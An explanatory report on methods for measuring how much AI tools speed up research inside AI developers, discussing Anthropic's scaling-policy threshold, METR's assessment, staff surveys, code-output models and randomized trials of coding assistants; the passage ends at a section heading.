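# Controlled comparisons inside AI developers: attributing research progress to AI tools

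## Why a developer's speedup is hard to attribute to its AI tools

In a controlled comparison inside an AI developer, some of the company's researchers, teams, tasks or working weeks get an AI tool, while the others go without it or keep an older one. The difference in results between those with the tool (the treatment group) and the others (the control group) is an estimate of the tool's effect. The companies that build the most capable AI models have an unusual reason to want that estimate, because their own staff use the models to build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that leading developers often use new models for internal research before releasing them. If the models speed up the research, better models arrive sooner, and those may speed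 it up again.

### A threshold with two conditions

A formal decision at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, depends on how much of the speedup comes from AI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for automated research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which it sets two conditions.

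One condition is that Anthropic must observe or expect its models' aggregate capabilities to improve at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. The new rate must also be double what the company would otherwise expect. The other condition is that it must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering. Anthropic lists more staff, more compute and higher general productivity as rival explanations.

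Crossing the line means that Anthropic classes the model as "highly capable". If Anthropic heavily redacts the public version of its risk report, at least one outside reviewer must then read a nearly complete version and publish a commentary. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it also commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

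Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading, but an outsider can't tell from either how much of the speedup AI caused.

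"Plausible" is a low bar. That is probably right for an alarm, because a company that waited for proof would wait too long. But it leaves a lot to judgment, and a developer that preferred not to cross the line could always attribute its speedup to spending on compute. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, had proposed a similar pair of conditions in March 2025, that three years' worth of software progress happens within 18 months and that this is plausibly due to AI. He expected the cause to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab", and suggested randomized trials and staff surveys to settle any remaining doubt and show outsiders the grounds for the judgment.

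Estimates of how much AI tools contributed to a developer's speedup can differ depending on what other causes they count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in computing power for research.

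### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Every developer can compare its progress before its staff had good AI tools with its progress since. That comparison is enough to check the speed condition, at least roughly, but it is of little use for determining whether the tools caused the speedup.

The same overall speedup can come from different mixes of added compute and better algorithms, as Anthropic's own worked example shows. Suppose a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so that its models improve as if it had scaled up ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a scaleup of 81. The developer could reach 81 by increasing compute and efficiency ninefold each, in which case algorithms improved at twice the usual pace and a bigger compute budget accounts for the rest. It could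 also reach 81 by tripling compute as usual and increasing efficiency 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic work in one.

Even a 27-fold gain in efficiency may have causes other than AI tools. The developer may have hired more or better researchers, given them more experiment compute (the shared computing power they use to test ideas), or bought better training data. Someone may also have had a very good idea that year.

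At Anthropic, computing budgets and staff grew while the AI tools improved. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Those figures cover the whole company, not just experiments, but researchers probably received some of the added compute. Staff had reached about 5,300 by the end of September, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The effects of these changes would be hard to separate in retrospect because they happened together and there are only a handful of model generations to fit them to.

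Some of the rival causes are themselves partly effects of AI. Tadepalli observes that a developer whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, because otherwise their ideas wait untested. AI tools can also add to the supply of training data. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading developer said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. A developer can defensibly count the extra compute and data as AI's contribution or exclude them, depending on the question it wants to answer. If it asks what AI did with the compute budget held fixed, it will get a smaller number than if it asks how the company would have fared had the tools never existed.

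### Counterfactuals and random assignment

Both questions depend on the effect of AI on a piece of research, which is the difference between how the work went with AI and how it would have gone without it. The unobserved alternative, in which the same work is done without AI, is called the counterfactual. The invented numbers below include the counterfactual for six research tasks.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI (hours) |
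|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| B | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| E | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| F | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | −2 |

AI saves a lot of time on some of these tasks and adds time to one of them. On average, it saves two hours. In real records, one of the two columns of hours is blank in every row, because each task is done only once.

Suppose the researchers choose when to use AI and use it for A, B and C, the short tasks. In their records, tasks with AI will average 5 hours and tasks without it 16, an apparent saving of 11 hours. This comparison is misleading even if the records are accurate, because the tasks done with AI were quicker to begin with. Comparing periods has the same problem when better tools arrive in the same quarter as a larger compute budget.

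With random assignment, a task's chance of getting AI doesn't depend on how long it would take without it. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six tasks for AI. If A, B and E get it, the treatment group comes out 5 hours faster than the control group. If C, D and F get it, the treatment group comes out an hour slower. The average over all 20 draws is exactly the true saving of two hours. With only six tasks, the estimate from any one trial will often be far off, but it isn't biased in either direction, and the errors shrink as the number of tasks grows.

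Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. Uplift must always be measured against a stated alternative. The gain over having no AI may be large even when the gain over last year's model is small, and a developer trying to determine what its newest model contributes will want to know the gain over last year's model.

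What a trial can detect also depends on its unit of randomization, meaning what is randomly assigned to have AI or not. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomized tasks. 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. A company could instead randomize people, teams, whole projects or periods of time. When tasks are randomized, a person who has learned new habits from AI carries them into the tasks without it. Randomizing people also captures changes in which tasks they take on, and randomizing teams captures changes in how colleagues divide the work.

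### From time on a task to the pace of AI

A trial needs an outcome as well as a unit, and the outcomes that are easy to measure are several steps removed from the one in Anthropic's threshold. The steps run from the time a task takes to a person's output, a team's output, the lab's algorithmic progress, and finally overall AI progress, which includes the growth of training runs as well as better algorithms. An effect can shrink or grow at each step.

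A speedup on one task doesn't translate directly into a speedup for the person doing it, because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who can get a set of charts in two minutes will ask for charts she would never have spent an afternoon drawing. AI looks spectacular on that task, but it didn't save her an afternoon, because without it she would have skipped the charts. Counts of output have the same defect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware sets beside it another of Anthropic's figures, a speedup of about 52 times that the Mythos Preview model achieved in an internal test of making training code run faster. The first figure measures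 the volume of code and the second measures how much faster a program runs, so neither can be converted into the other or into a rate of discovery.

AI tools speed up a team's research less than an individual's work, because the slower steps limit the team's pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. If writing and debugging code takes up 40% of a project, and AI makes that part five times as fast, the project still takes 68% as long as before, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast overall. The remaining work may also grow, as when eight people with AI produce more code than the one colleague who understands the system can review.

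A speedup measured in individual teams may not carry over to the whole lab. Teams compete for experiment compute, so thirty teams that each generate twice as many ideas cannot test twice as many on the same machines. They may also find the same improvement twice. But the lab can also gain more than its teams' individual speedups would suggest, because one team's discovery can go into every model the lab trains afterward. A tool that helped a single team at the right moment might therefore matter more than one that saved everyone an hour a day.

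Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, put numbers on these last steps in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply to a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic had reported from a staff survey in April 2026. Redwood interprets the gain as serial labor acceleration, the factor by which staff without AI would have to be sped up, in meetings and thinking as much as in coding, to match staff with AI. It estimates that a factor of 4 in that sense makes algorithms improve only about 2.15 times as fast (the research acceleration), because experiment compute has not grown. Overall AI progress becomes only about 1.75 times as fast, because larger training runs supply part of it regardless. Redwood guessed that the true serial labor acceleration was about 1.55.

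Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress, the last step in this chain. Readers pointed out that an earlier wording could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in April to rule that out. Redwood estimates that staff would have to be a little over 5 times faster for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates 4 to 9 times when the acceleration begins and perhaps 10 once it has lasted some months, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. That would be about 40 times if its survey figure measured the same thing, but Redwood doubted that it did.

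Because of that spread, one good trial would not settle the matter. If a flawless experiment found a sixfold serial labor acceleration, the lab would have passed the threshold on Redwood's numbers but would be far short of a requirement of 40. Toner and colleagues report a similar disagreement among the experts at their workshop, whose forecasts rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not bring them together. A trial can still narrow the dispute considerably by measuring how much the tools speed up the staff, which would otherwise be a guess, but estimating how much that speeds up research progress requires separate evidence.

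### A hypothetical lab

A hypothetical lab shows the scale of these difficulties. It employs 240 researchers in 30 teams of eight, all sharing one pool of compute for experiments. If each researcher finishes one task a week, a trial that randomizes tasks has 240 new units every week. A trial that randomizes researchers has 240 units in total, with 120 in each group, and one that randomizes teams has 30, with 15 in each group. If the lab instead switched its tools on or off by the month, it would have 12 units in a year.

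In any of these trials, the lab can compare task times between the two groups, and when the groups are made up of teams, it can also compare finished projects. It cannot compare algorithmic progress or overall AI progress this way, because the 15 teams with AI and the 15 without it all contribute to the same next model, so there is no separate model for each group whose capability could be measured.

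## What developers and evaluators measure without a control group

A lab has only one line of models, so anyone measuring its progress has to follow those models over time and use other evidence to find the cause of a speedup. METR did this at Anthropic in the assessment it published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

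### The slope of a capability index

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio of the slopes depends on an analyst's choices as well as on the measured benchmark scores. When METR varied those choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end, which would mean almost no acceleration, falls outside the confidence interval because that interval reflects only the noise within one version of the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models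 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The choice of which Anthropic models to include in the fit matters a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are also consistent with capabilities having jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The distinction matters because Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and a lab can get a one-time gain from building a larger model without its research having sped up.

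METR judged from these measurements that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure.

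The guess about AI's share compounds the uncertainty about the speedup. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone brought the pace to about 1.7. If the pace actually rose only to 1.4, the same share brings it to about 1.3. If the pace did rise to 1.9 but AI caused less than half of the rise, as Tadepalli estimates, AI alone brought it to less than 1.45.

A training technique, rather than AI tools, could explain why the scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a running thread begun in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), points out that the scores of OpenAI's models on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast that year. This happened around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding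 agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

This comparison informally uses OpenAI as a control group. OpenAI's scores kept rising along the steeper line after 2024, which undercuts one argument for AI's role: that a new technique would give only a brief burst, so a lasting speedup must have a continuing cause such as automation. The persistence of Anthropic's speedup therefore can't show what caused it. If METR has better evidence, it is in the part that outsiders cannot read.

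### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a series with a much sharper bend. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

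The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. The ratio of the new slope to the old one is so large partly because the old slope was close to zero.

OpenAI's models kept improving during that flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's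 chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in December and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, and might now overrate its progress since.

The capability indices do not show the bend that appears in the loss record. METR has suggested that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. Measurement error is another possibility. Mowshowitz mentions that the sample of text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

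If the bend is real, AI may have caused it, but so may a backlog of earlier research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research at an ordinary pace, the results arrived in the same few months, and OpenAI then had plenty of unused computing power to apply them to. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that any other explanation has to be better supported than this one. That seems fair, because a graph of results by date would look the same whether the ideas came quickly in 2026 or slowly since 2024.

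### Asking the staff

Another method is to survey the people who use the tools, which Anthropic has done several times. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic drew on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, which shifts the result by about six percentage points. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence that had appeared in the meantime.

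Larger surveys came before and after that one. Anthropic surveyed 132 people in 2025, and the fourfold gain it reported for Mythos Preview came from a poll of about 130 people on Slack, the workplace chat service. Reported gains have risen quickly. *wunan's Shortform* relays an earlier survey of heavy users in which the median answer was a doubling and the mean was more than a tripling. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. By November 2026, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

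Cotra is surprised by how closely the 12 matches her own calculation that staff must be about ten times as fast. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling and so can't show that it did. It is also unclear what the people who answered 12 meant.

A survey question can be about speed (how long today's tasks would have taken without AI) or value (how much more the person's work is now worth). Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish her usual 40 hours of work in 30, then spends the ten hours she saved on dashboards that would have taken her 90 hours without AI. She did 130 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so she can truthfully report working more than three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much to her team as five hours of her usual work, the value of her week's work rose by only an eighth.

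METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, which it ran between February and April 2026. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked about value in three ways. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median answers about value were between 1.4 and 2, while the median answer about speed was 3. METR guesses that Anthropic's employees have been answering something closer to the speed question, which would make their figures too high as estimates of value.

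Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had badly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Another problem is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or staff who study productivity as well as the people doing the work.

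### From merged code to researcher uplift

It would be better to estimate the gain without having to ask people. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to do this using the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge into the company's shared codebase, which Anthropic can count. Code merged per engineer was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much to reduce that figure, given that researchers also read, think, plan and talk.

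He starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code written by 8 and does nothing for the other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the middle of what the people he asked found reasonable, and so estimates that coding tools alone accelerate serial labor by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

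The formula assumes a fixed degree to which extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general version that lets this vary through an extra parameter, the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is low when code is useless without matching amounts of other work and high when one can largely replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labor acceleration |
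|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift their hours away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make them enormously faster per hour. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, but Kwa shows that this is a coincidence of the eightfold increase and would not happen if code output had risen by a factor of 3 or 30.

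The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed though he says he is quite unsure of it. If coding took up a third of researchers' time before AI, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is exactly 2, but if it took up 70%, the estimate is 4.3. Anthropic could probably narrow that range from its own records, but outsiders can't.

Kwa's method also treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2023, and he gives several reasons why it may not be. AI probably helps more with unimportant code than with important code, and adjusting for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write wordy code. In the randomized trial by Becker and colleagues, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase in code per contributor is about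 4.4 times, and the estimate drops to around 2. He doubts that padding explains much more of the increase, because code per contributor had reached 2.5 times the old level by the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then more than tripled in six months without the models becoming much wordier.

The remaining objections are about whether the extra code is useful for research. Much of it may belong to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which earn money but don't produce better models. People write some of it because coding with AI is fun, or because merged code is an easy way to look productive. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so if they write a lot of code, it must be worth writing. One reader argued that someone who is sure that code can't replace thinking could conclude from the same figures that researchers are wasting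 time on code.

Kwa thinks the factor is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One of them assumed that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that half of what remains has very little value. That leaves about 2.7 times as much useful code and, by the same square root, an acceleration of about 1.6, close to Redwood's guess of 1.55. Neither figure requires implausible assumptions. Some of the disagreement would be easy to resolve, for instance by having a model strip every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and comparing how much each shrinks.

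Kwa also estimates that staff would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, while Redwood estimates a little over 5 times. Both use the same formula to calculate how much faster staff speed up research. But a factor of 3.5 would double only the pace of algorithmic progress, not the overall progress that Anthropic's threshold refers to.

### What a control group would add

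Surveys would benefit most from a control group. An employee who says that AI doubled the value of her month has to imagine what that month would have been like without AI, whereas a trial can observe people working without it. A developer could also ask trial participants its usual survey question, compare their answers with the measured effect, and use the difference to correct later surveys. METR knows of only one study, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that has collected both kinds of evidence from the same people.

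METR has come close to proposing another controlled trial. In a survey, it asked people how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR doesn't put much weight on that figure, and suggests that a future survey should take the tools away from respondents for a month with some probability, so that people answer seriously. If a lottery decided who lost access, those people would also be a control group.

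A control group would show how much code similar people merge in the same month without AI, under the same deadlines and pressure to look productive. If both groups tracked their hours, the developer could also check whether people shift their time as Kwa's model predicts. Somebody would still have to judge whether the extra code was worth having.

A trial can help with the capability index and the loss record only indirectly, by testing whether AI's effect on staff is large enough to explain the bend. If Anthropic found that its tools made researchers 1.5 times as fast, then on Cotra's or Redwood's assumptions AI could not have caused most of a doubling, and other explanations, such as a late-arriving technique, would become much more plausible. A speedup of 10 times would make them less plausible.

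The trend lines cover effects that a trial would struggle to capture, such as those of one team's discovery on the rest of the lab, or of every agent that ran overnight without being assigned to a group. They also go back to before AI contributed much to the research, which is the baseline that Anthropic's threshold requires. A trial that starts now can compare staff with and without today's tools, but the staff without them would still be working in a codebase that AI largely wrote, on models that AI helped to build.

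## Trials that randomize individual tasks

The smallest unit a developer can randomize is a single task. Becker and colleagues at METR used this design between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

### METR's trial of early 2025

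Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split anything longer than about two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecast, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on the task. In total, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They chose the order of their tasks, submitted each change for the project's usual review, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review.

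The developers also recorded their screens so METR could check the reported times and look for cheating. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, METR found three in which the developer used it anyway. In about 16% of the recordings where AI was allowed, the developer never prompted a model. The trial therefore estimates the effect of allowing AI, which may differ somewhat from the effect of using it.

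METR fitted this equation to the results:

log(time taken) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

"AI allowed" is 1 if AI is allowed on the task and 0 if it isn't, and ε is the error term. Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β, so β is the effect METR wanted to measure. METR estimated that allowing AI increased the time by 19%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

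The forecasts matter because the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so one group could easily get more of the long ones by chance. Developers had forecast that, without AI, the tasks later assigned to AI would take an average of 116 minutes and the others 106 minutes. The tasks with AI took 34% longer in a simple comparison of average times, and 19% longer in the regression, which adjusts for the difference in difficulty.

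Adding the forecasts removes a lot of noise, and it doesn't bias the estimate because developers made them before the coin flip. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so the forecasts account for roughly 35% of the variation in actual times. If that also holds for the logarithms of the times, METR would have needed about 50% more tasks to get an equally precise estimate without the forecasts.

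The result surprised nearly everyone, including the people who had done the work.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 times as fast |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 times |
| Developers' belief afterward | −20% | 1.25 times |
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84 times |

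In a later update, METR (2026) gave the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is far from the 20% saving the developers thought they had made.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how much difference AI made, and many hours of using the tools barely changed their minds. They put their speed with AI at 1.25 times their speed without it, which is about 1.5 times the measured figure of 0.84. That ratio comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hold elsewhere, including in a lab's staff surveys.

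METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and in recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

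These results are now dated. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and one of them, who works on the code of the website LessWrong, later wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had already become far more capable. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than the first trial had indicated, but a second trial gave only very weak evidence of how much, mainly because more developers refused to work without AI. The 2025 estimate doesn't measure what current agents do for a research lab. The trial is still useful for its design and as evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

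### What a task trial gains and misses

Randomizing tasks makes each person their own control. If one developer is twice as fast as another, they are faster both with and without AI, so the difference doesn't distort the comparison. The design also produces a lot of data from a few people, but it reveals little about any one of them. The LessWrong developer later learned that their personal estimate ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup.

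The same developer said they hadn't submitted work that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, or large open-ended projects that were hard to write up as a task. AI might have helped more with that work than with the tasks they did submit, in which case the trial underestimated its benefit.

Work that people take on only because AI has made it faster can push the estimate the other way. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and changing code. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so she now does four documents and eight code changes. With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

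The gain in the value of her work is between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new tasks. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by 41%. The range widens when AI has a larger effect. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

A lab could use this by running the same trial on two lists of tasks, one from its records before AI tools and one from its current work. The gain in value should fall between the two estimates, but only if people divide their time well and know how much AI speeds up each kind of task. METR warns that the order of the estimates can reverse when they don't, and its own trial found that developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

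Time is also a poor measure if the quality of the work changes. In the 2025 trial, the projects' reviewers kept standards fairly constant, and developers spent an average of 15 minutes revising their work after review when AI was allowed and 9 when it wasn't, a statistically insignificant difference. Developers could still do more than a task required, but those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against expanded tasks as the cause of the slowdown. In METR's later trial, some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Research results aren't held to comparable review standards unless the lab sets them.

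Parallel work is harder to account for. Suppose a researcher has three tasks that would each take 40 minutes by hand. With AI agents, each takes an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of her attention, so she runs all three at once and finishes in an hour. If she records an hour for each task, AI appears to have made each one take 50% longer, even though she did two hours' work in one. Some developers in METR's later trial said they had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. In an exploratory analysis of transcripts from coding agents, METR (2026) suggests that running more agents at once may save more time.

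A lab could ask people to log the time they actively spend on each task instead of the elapsed time, but their logs may be inaccurate if they switch tasks every few minutes. It could also count what people finish in a week, but then it would have to randomize weeks or people, because randomizing tasks would mix work done with and without AI in the same week. An agent working on an AI task may also interrupt someone doing a task by hand, so that AI slows down the work it is being compared with.

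Task times also leave out the slower steps that limit a whole project. METR (2026) imagined one of its own future projects taking around 42 days, with only about 8 hours of work by agents. If the agents became infinitely fast, the project would finish less than 1% sooner, but a trial that sampled only the agents' tasks would measure an enormous speedup. Such a trial can also understate the benefit of AI. If AI makes a pilot experiment faster to run, and the result saves a team from working on a bad idea for two months, the trial counts the hours saved on the pilot but not the two months.

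### The same task for everyone

A trial can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues did this with 96 software engineers at Google in the summer of 2024 (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They randomized people because anyone who did the same task twice would remember the first attempt.

The engineers started with ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to build a service that recorded messages from a fictional product in Google's internal storage. They finished when the code passed all its tests. The researchers had tried the task on eight other engineers and expected it to take between half an hour and two and a half hours. All 96 participants were trained to use three AI features, which completed code as they typed, adapted pasted code to its new location, and wrote code from a description. Then 48 did the task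 with these features on and 48 with them off, while Google's software logged the time they took.

Those who finished took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, hours of coding per day and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. The 95% confidence interval, converted from logarithms, runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the adjusted estimate is not statistically significant. The unadjusted comparison was significant.

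Google had six times as many participants as METR, but METR's interval is a little over half as wide as Google's on the logarithmic scale. One reason is that each Google engineer contributed one task time, so much of the difference between fast and slow engineers remains as noise. Those times ranged from 4 to 271 minutes. METR's estimate is more precise, but its 246 tasks came from only 16 people, who may not be typical.

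The Google design rules out selective task lists, and its tests set the same minimum standard for everyone, but its result depends heavily on which task the researchers picked and whom they recruited. An earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, with mostly freelance programmers, had found a 56% speedup from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Paradis and colleagues think the difference in participants is the more likely reason for their smaller figure. Becker and colleagues point to the earlier trial's task, a very basic web server, which they consider unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to a lot of code in the model's training data. Both explanations are plausible, and because the two trials differ in task, tool and participants, comparing them doesn't show which is right.

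Google was also evaluating its own product. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out bias from this, and explain that outside developers couldn't take part because the tools were only available inside the company. An AI lab testing an unreleased model on its own staff would be in the same position.

### Research tasks inside an AI lab

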